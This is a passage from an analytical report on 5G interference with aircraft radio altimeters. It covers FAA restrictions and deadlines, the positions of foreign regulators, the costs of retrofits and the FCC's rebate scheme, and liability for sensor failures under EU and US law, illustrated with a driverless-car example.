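In 2022 the FAA assessed airports individually. It will no longer do so, and the restrictions will apply throughout the 48 states, even to a helicopter that works far from any mast. This is harsh on some operators, but it avoids a return to thousands of notices that change as the network grows.

The restrictions do not cover terrain warning, collision avoidance or wind-shear alerts. Near a mast, these systems may give a false alarm or fail to give a warning. The FAA found that their reduced performance over this limited period "does not create an unsafe condition". The legal test for issuing an airworthiness directive is whether such a condition exists. The FAA will leave in place a 2021 safety alert to pilots about the risk.

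Elsewhere in the rule, the FAA argues against extending the 2034 deadline because more time would make crashes into terrain and mid-air collisions more likely. Both statements can be true if the added risk in any one year is small. But the FAA accepts some extra risk for private pilots and their passengers without quantifying it. According to Wilder, the FAA said before the FCC's vote that the order would "ensure the functionality" of terrain warning systems, but for an aircraft with an old altimeter, this will not be assured until the owner replaces the altimeter.

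### Decisions in other countries

Aircraft cross borders, so foreign regulators also have an interest in what the FAA requires. EASA asked the FAA to wait for the joint US and European altimeter standard, arguing that interference tolerance cannot be completely separated from an altimeter's other requirements. An airline might buy a unit that meets the FAA's mask and then have to replace it if European rules required the full standard.

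The FAA lets each airline choose between a modified version of an existing altimeter, which may be available sooner, and one built to the new standard, which may be a safer purchase for an aircraft that also flies in Europe. The standards bodies plan to publish the new standard in March 2027, eight months after the FAA's rule. The FAA does not expect their interference limits to differ from its own, but if they do, it will use its own when approving equipment. EASA's concern about a second replacement is reasonable, but waiting for the standard would have left airlines even less time before the 2030 deadline.

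That deadline also applies to large aircraft that foreign airlines fly to the United States, but the FCC's rebates do not cover them. Neenan (2026) reported in *International Airlines Seek Rebates for Gear Upgrades Tied to FCC Auction Rules* that international airlines were still seeking a share of the rebates in September 2026.

The FAA has had to react to a Canadian government decision on 5G. In March 2026, Transport Canada told it that changes to 5G protections on 1 July would expose helicopter altimeters to more severe interference. In October, the FAA proposed limits for US-registered helicopters in Canadian airspace, according to *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* (Walsh, 2026). Those whose altimeters cannot tolerate the interference would not be allowed to use certain autopilot modes or make certain take-offs, landings or offshore approaches.

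About 1,128 US helicopters may have the equipment for the affected operations. The FAA estimates that changing each flight manual would cost $85, but an operator that can no longer use an offshore approach in bad weather could lose far more. Canada gave the FAA about four months' notice, but the proposal still came three months after the change.

Governments will next discuss spectrum near the altimeters' band at the World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in 2027. One proposal is to identify frequencies from 4.4 GHz upwards for mobile networks. US carriers want the American delegation to support it, while aviation groups fear interference, as Neenan reported in *Carriers, Aviation at Odds on WRC Positions* (2026). By late August the American side had not agreed on a common position.

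The FAA's mask gives a rough idea of what might fit. An altimeter 35 feet from a full-power base station needs a tolerance of 6.4 dB, including the 6 dB margin. Above the altimeters' band, the mask first reaches that level at 4,450 MHz, so a service as strong as US 5G would have to leave at least the first 50 MHz empty or reduce its power there. It would also need its own limit on unwanted emissions, because the FCC's new limit applies only to C-band licensees.

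In the United States, federal users hold most of the spectrum just above 4.4 GHz, so NTIA would have a larger role than it did in the C-band. The State Department also has a role because it leads the U.S. delegation to the conference. Even if the conference approves mobile use, each government will still decide whether to license it.

### Did law, a deadline or goodwill make 2026 work?

Chris Sununu of Airlines for America and Ajit Pai of CTIA, who head the two main trade associations, attribute the agreement to cooperation and political pressure. Their Roll Call article, *Aviation and wireless get it right, and create a model* (2026), describes engineers from both industries sharing data and testing one another's assumptions. They think this would "probably not" have happened without the White House, which kept everyone negotiating. Both men represent industries that gained from the agreement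 and depend on the same administration for future decisions. Pai also chaired the FCC when it issued the 2020 order.

Political pressure may have sped up the cooperation, but some of it started before that administration took office. On 7 November 2024, the FAA and the Aerospace Industries Association held a government and industry meeting to discuss what would happen after the voluntary commitments expired. The FCC asked for information on altimeters in February 2025, five months before Congress passed the auction law.

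The law forced the two sides to settle on a date, because bidders needed to know when they could transmit. The FCC has now set the auction to start on 27 April 2027, according to SatNews' *FCC Sets April 27, 2027 Start Date for Upper C-Band Auction* (2026). CTIA had wanted airlines to finish refitting in 2029, and the aircraft maker ATR had asked for the end of 2036. The main aviation groups agreed to move from 2032 to late 2030 if aircraft operators received rebates.

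A deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 auction also had a fixed date and the FAA's request to move it failed. By 2026, however, carriers had paid for licences they could not fully use and airlines had refitted aircraft in a hurry, so both industries knew how expensive a failure would be. The FAA could also make the new licences less valuable by restricting flights again. This gave the FCC a practical reason to accommodate the FAA, even though the FAA had no formal power over it.

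Goodwill seems to have mattered least to the 2026 agreement. Within about a month of the paired rules, the same industries were at odds over the frequencies above 4.4 GHz, where they had no auction date to meet and no rebates on offer. This is only one comparison, and the conference involves other bands and interests, but it suggests that the agreement depended on its particular incentives and that similar agreements will not follow automatically.

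The timetable could still slip. Boeing estimates it can certify most of its fleet within 12 to 18 months of receiving an approved altimeter. If altimeter makers got approval as soon as the new standard came out in March 2027, Boeing would finish between March and September 2028. Cathay Pacific says it needs two years and nine months to refit 48 aircraft, so it would have to start by the end of March 2028. Airlines that choose modified versions of existing altimeters may be able to start sooner.

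The FAA says it cannot move the first deadline if the altimeters are late, because carriers may begin transmitting the next day. It can let individual aircraft keep flying with restrictions. CTIA argues that aviation alone should bear the consequences of a missed deadline. Congress fixed only the date of the auction, so the FCC could in principle delay the new transmissions, but by then the winning bidders will have paid for a start in December 2030. The FAA plans regular meetings to spot delays early and intends to ask airlines for their refitting plans by the end of 2026, but airlines will not have to submit them.

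## Who pays for the fix and who is liable if it fails

How quickly airlines refit depends partly on who pays. In its July 2026 rule, the FAA estimates the cost of replacing altimeters across the civil fleet at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. The agency multiplied the number of altimeters by a price, including installation, of $80,000 to $120,000 each for aeroplanes and $40,000 for helicopters. US airlines have 18,423 altimeters, which would cost about $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion to replace.

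| Operators | Low estimate ($ million) | High estimate ($ million) | Rebates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | 1,474 | 2,211 | Yes |
| US charter and commuter operators | 675 | 970 | Yes |
| US private, business and other aircraft | 1,685 | 2,467 | Yes |
| Large aircraft of foreign airlines | 891 | 1,336 | No |
| Other foreign aircraft | 97 | 145 | No |
| Total (rounded) | 4,821 | 7,129 | |

These altimeters are not yet on sale, so their prices are uncertain. In January the FAA assumed a price of $80,000 per aeroplane altimeter, a figure from its 2023 orders, and warned that the real price might be higher. It left military and federal law-enforcement aircraft out of the total because it lacked data on them.

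The cost is hardest on small operators. At the January price, a charter company with fewer than 20 employees would have paid $155,000 on average, against average revenue of $2.9 million a year. About 90% of operators in the private category have only one aircraft, and some of them could legally remove the altimeter instead of replacing it. Removing it would also disable the warnings that depend on it, so helping these owners pay for a replacement could be justified on safety grounds, whoever ought to bear the cost.

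### What the rebates cover

The FCC requires winners of the Upper C-band auction to fund rebates for US aircraft owners and operators as a condition of their new licences. The FCC expects the rebates to total $3.83 billion to $5.71 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Airline Rebates Could Reach $5.7 Billion After Upper C-Band Auction* (2026). The FAA estimates the total at $3.8 billion to $5.6 billion.

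The FCC chose to pay fixed rebates instead of repaying actual costs. Altimeter owners hold no licences in the band being auctioned, and checking invoices for tens of thousands of units would be slow and cause disputes. Vertical Aviation International's *New FAA rule sets radio altimeter retrofit deadlines* tells helicopter operators that a claimant's invoice will not determine the payment. An operator with an old aircraft that is hard to retrofit may therefore receive less than it spends. The FAA's estimate assumes that rebates equal the full cost for US operators, so it does not account for this possible shortfall.

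In October 2026 the FCC proposed categories and dollar amounts for rebates on radio altimeter upgrades, as Ryan reported in *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (2026). The payment would depend on the type of aircraft, the number of altimeters and the complexity of the work. Aircraft flown under the general operating rules, including most private aircraft, would qualify only if they were registered in the United States and received their first airworthiness certificate before 1 July 2031. Owners might have to submit maintenance records as proof. The comment period ended on 16 November.

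The auction must finish by 4 July 2027, and the FAA expects funding 6 to 12 months later, so the money may not be available until mid-2028. An airline that buys altimeters before then will have to finance them itself at first. Large airlines can submit claims until the end of June 2031 and other operators until the end of April 2035, in each case six months after their compliance deadline.

Foreign operators get no rebates, although they face $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion of the cost, about a fifth of the total. The FAA points out that some can limit their costs by refitting only the aircraft they use on American routes. That is the practical case for excluding them, but it is a weak reason to make a foreign airline pay for equipment that its American competitor gets at the auction winners' expense. On 31 August 2026 the International Air Transport Association (IATA) challenged the exclusion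 in a federal appeals court in Washington, Neenan reported.

### What operators paid the first time

Airlines had no such programme when they modified their altimeters for the Lower C-band. IATA (2023) put the cost to airlines of upgrading whole fleets at more than $638 million. The FAA's estimate that year was $35.2 million, according to *FAA Finalizes Deadlines for Airlines to Retrofit Airplane Altimeters*, a notice from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE).

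The two figures measure different things. The FAA's earlier proposal counted only about 1,000 US aircraft that still needed work, and assumed that 820 of them would need just a filter. It put the total cost at $26 million, or about $26,000 per aircraft, and the FAA raised that total to $35.2 million in its final order. One large airline told IATA that upgrading existing altimeters cost $52,000 per aircraft and replacing them cost $80,000, according to Inside Towers' *Foreign Airlines Say FAA Underestimated 5G Retrofit Costs*.

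The FAA's January 2026 proposal lists more than 7,500 modified aircraft but gives no total cost. At $26,000 to $80,000 per aircraft, the modifications would have cost roughly $200 million to $600 million. IATA's figure therefore looks somewhat high, since many aircraft needed only filters, but is probably much closer than the FAA's to what the industry spent.

IATA also warned that airlines might have to retrofit most of their aircraft twice, according to Fierce Sensors' *Airlines foresee summer travel snafus over altimeter shortage*. The 2026 rule makes that second retrofit necessary.

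### Whether wireless carriers should pay

Neenan (2026) reported in *Airlines Want Reimbursement for Retrofitting Gear After Upper C-Band Auction* that CTIA opposed paying for the second retrofit. CTIA argued that such payments are for users who must leave a band so that the winning bidders can use it. The wireless industry had paid satellite companies $9.7 billion to clear the Lower C-band and was willing to pay them again, but altimeters are staying in their own band. CTIA also said the upgrades would have happened without the auction, because work on a new altimeter standard had been under way for years.

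Airlines for America replied that the auction was forcing its members into "an entirely new and unexpected expense", the retrofit of every aircraft already in service.

CTIA's second argument has some merit, but it better supports reducing the payment than eliminating it. A new standard does not by itself make anyone replace working equipment, and the FAA assumes that today's aircraft will fly for another 20 years on average. Suppose an airline would have bought a $100,000 altimeter in ten years anyway. At 7% interest, it could cover that purchase by setting aside about $51,000 today. Buying now costs it about $49,000 extra, or roughly half the price.

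The FCC accepted part of CTIA's legal argument, agreeing that its usual framework for relocation payments does not strictly cover users of a neighbouring band. It had never used the framework for them before. It relied instead on its general power to attach conditions to licences, citing the "unique circumstances" of the altimeters, so users of other neighbouring bands cannot count on the same treatment.

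In January the FAA described the auction as an externality, meaning that one party's actions impose uncompensated costs on others. The agency assumed that the auction would go ahead and that it would have to restrict flights without new altimeters. To illustrate the potential cost of restrictions, it calculated that grounding all 8,014 US airline aircraft for four days would cost $4.8 billion, more than the whole retrofit.

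By the FAA's count, however, the restrictions would ground only 295 of those aircraft. At the same $150,000 a day each, the losses would take about a month to reach the $1.36 billion the FAA then expected US airlines to spend on altimeters. The retrofit is still the better choice because the aircraft will fly for years, but the four-day comparison greatly exaggerates how soon it pays off.

By July the FAA had switched to assuming that nobody would bid without the rule, partly because bidders would also have to fund the rebates and pay satellite operators to move. If the rule makes the licences usable, the licensees benefit from the new altimeters, which is a good reason to charge them. Even without the rule, some companies would probably bid, but offer less.

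Bidders may also pass much of the cost of the rebates on to the US Treasury, which receives the auction proceeds, by bidding less. A carrier that values a licence at $1 billion and expects to owe $50 million in rebates has reason to stop bidding at $950 million. Fixed rebates help here too, because bidders can estimate them in advance.

### How the rebates brought the date forward

Airlines first expected to finish refitting in 2032. In March 2026, aviation groups told the FCC that most large aircraft could be ready in the last quarter of 2029. A smaller number of regional aircraft, which need a newly designed unit, could follow by the third quarter of 2030. Airlines for America made this timetable conditional on reimbursement and extra payments for speed. The FCC granted only the reimbursement, though it may consider the compliance deadline when it sets the amounts.

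Money can shorten the schedule because manufacturers have more reason to invest early if they know their customers will have help paying. According to the FAA, flight-critical avionics normally take two to four years to develop, and expanding production for a surge in orders and then cutting it again may raise costs. But airlines had an obvious interest in linking speed to payment. The rebates and the firm deadline arrived together, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the rebates.

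### Claims after an accident

The rebates pay for equipment but do not determine who would compensate people hurt when a sensor fails. An injured person might claim against the system's maker, its operator or the outside actor.

A passenger on an international flight usually has the simplest claim, against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must pay proven losses from an injury or death in an accident, up to a little over $200,000 per passenger, even if nobody was at fault. Above that amount, it can avoid liability by proving it was not negligent or that a third party's wrongful act was the sole cause. A mobile carrier transmitting within its licence has arguably done nothing wrongful, so an airline would more likely defend its own conduct, for example by showing it had obeyed the FAA's restrictions.

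Claims against makers in Europe will increasingly come under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under both, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product.

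Under Article 13 of the new directive, when a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the maker still owes the victim full compensation, though it can seek a contribution from the third party under national law. The 1985 directive had the same rule. Because of the rule, the victim doesn't have to divide the blame for an accident between the car and a road contractor.

But the victim must first show that the product was defective, and an outside change can make this difficult. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider when it went on the market or, if the maker kept control of it afterwards, when that control ended. An altimeter sold in 1995 would probably not become defective because someone built a 5G mast in 2022, and claims against its maker would normally have expired after ten years anyway.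 A maker that still controls its driverless car's software, however, cannot escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold if the defect came from the lack of an update needed to keep it safe.

The new directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the maker fails to comply. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This could matter a great deal with a neural network, because an injured cyclist has no practical way to find out why it misread a junction. The maker can still rebut the presumption.

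Airlines cannot use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled flights, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. The directive also does not make a fleet operator liable unless the operator made or substantially modified the vehicle. Otherwise, the operator's liability depends on national law, which varies. Germany, for example, makes a vehicle's keeper liable up to a cap for injuries the vehicle causes, even if the keeper was not at fault. Claims against an outside actor usually require proof of fault.

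### Is obeying a regulator's limits a defence?

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A third party's act does not excuse the maker if the maker should have planned for that kind of event, but an extraordinary act may excuse it.

Meeting a federal safety standard helps a maker's defence but usually does not decide the case. Federal vehicle law explicitly preserves claims against makers that complied with its standards. Courts make exceptions when a lawsuit would undermine a choice the regulator deliberately left open. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the government had wanted to let carmakers choose among several safety devices. In aviation, a federal appeals court held in *Sikkelee v. Precision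 Airmotive* (2016) that FAA approval of a design does not generally rule out a claim that the design was defective.

EU law gives manufacturers a narrow defence when obeying the law caused the defect. An altimeter maker that only just met a required tolerance could not normally use this defence, because a minimum requirement does not stop anyone from building a better altimeter.

A mobile carrier that kept to its licence may have a better defence than the altimeter's maker. In *Broyde v. Gotham Tower* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a nuisance claim over radio interference with home electronics because Congress had left such interference to the FCC. A carrier would probably make the same argument after an air crash, but it might fail because communications law preserves some ordinary legal remedies and a fatal accident is very different from a disturbed television. Suing the government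 would be even harder. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred claims over how the FAA had chosen to check aircraft designs, and the FCC's choice of a power limit would probably be protected in a similar way.

### A driverless car and a leftover lane line

Suppose a contractor repaints a junction but leaves the old lane line partly visible. A driverless car, built and run by one company, follows the old line and hits a cyclist. The cyclist's losses come to $1 million, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost pay and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The court finds the car defective because leftover lines are common at roadworks, and it assigns 60% of the responsibility to the company and 40% to the contractor.

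Under the EU directive, the cyclist could claim the whole $1 million from the company, which could then try to recover $400,000 from the contractor. If the contractor were bankrupt, the company would bear that loss.

In California, each defendant is liable for all of the medical bills and lost pay, but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. The cyclist could collect $840,000 from the company, made up of $600,000 for medical bills and lost pay and 60% of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. If the contractor were bankrupt, the cyclist would lose the other $160,000.

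A jury might well assign the company more than 60% of the fault if its own monitoring records showed that five of its cars had swerved at the junction that morning. The contractor's share might fall if the city had published the new layout two weeks earlier and the company had ignored it.

The cyclist's position is much worse if everyone acted reasonably. Suppose the contractor removed the old line and followed the official manual exactly, but an unusual combination of fresh paint and low sun still misled the car. If the court decides that no reasonable design would have handled those conditions, there is no defect, and Article 13 does not help the cyclist. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper would probably still have to pay, up to the cap. In California, the cyclist might recover nothing from either the company or the contractor.
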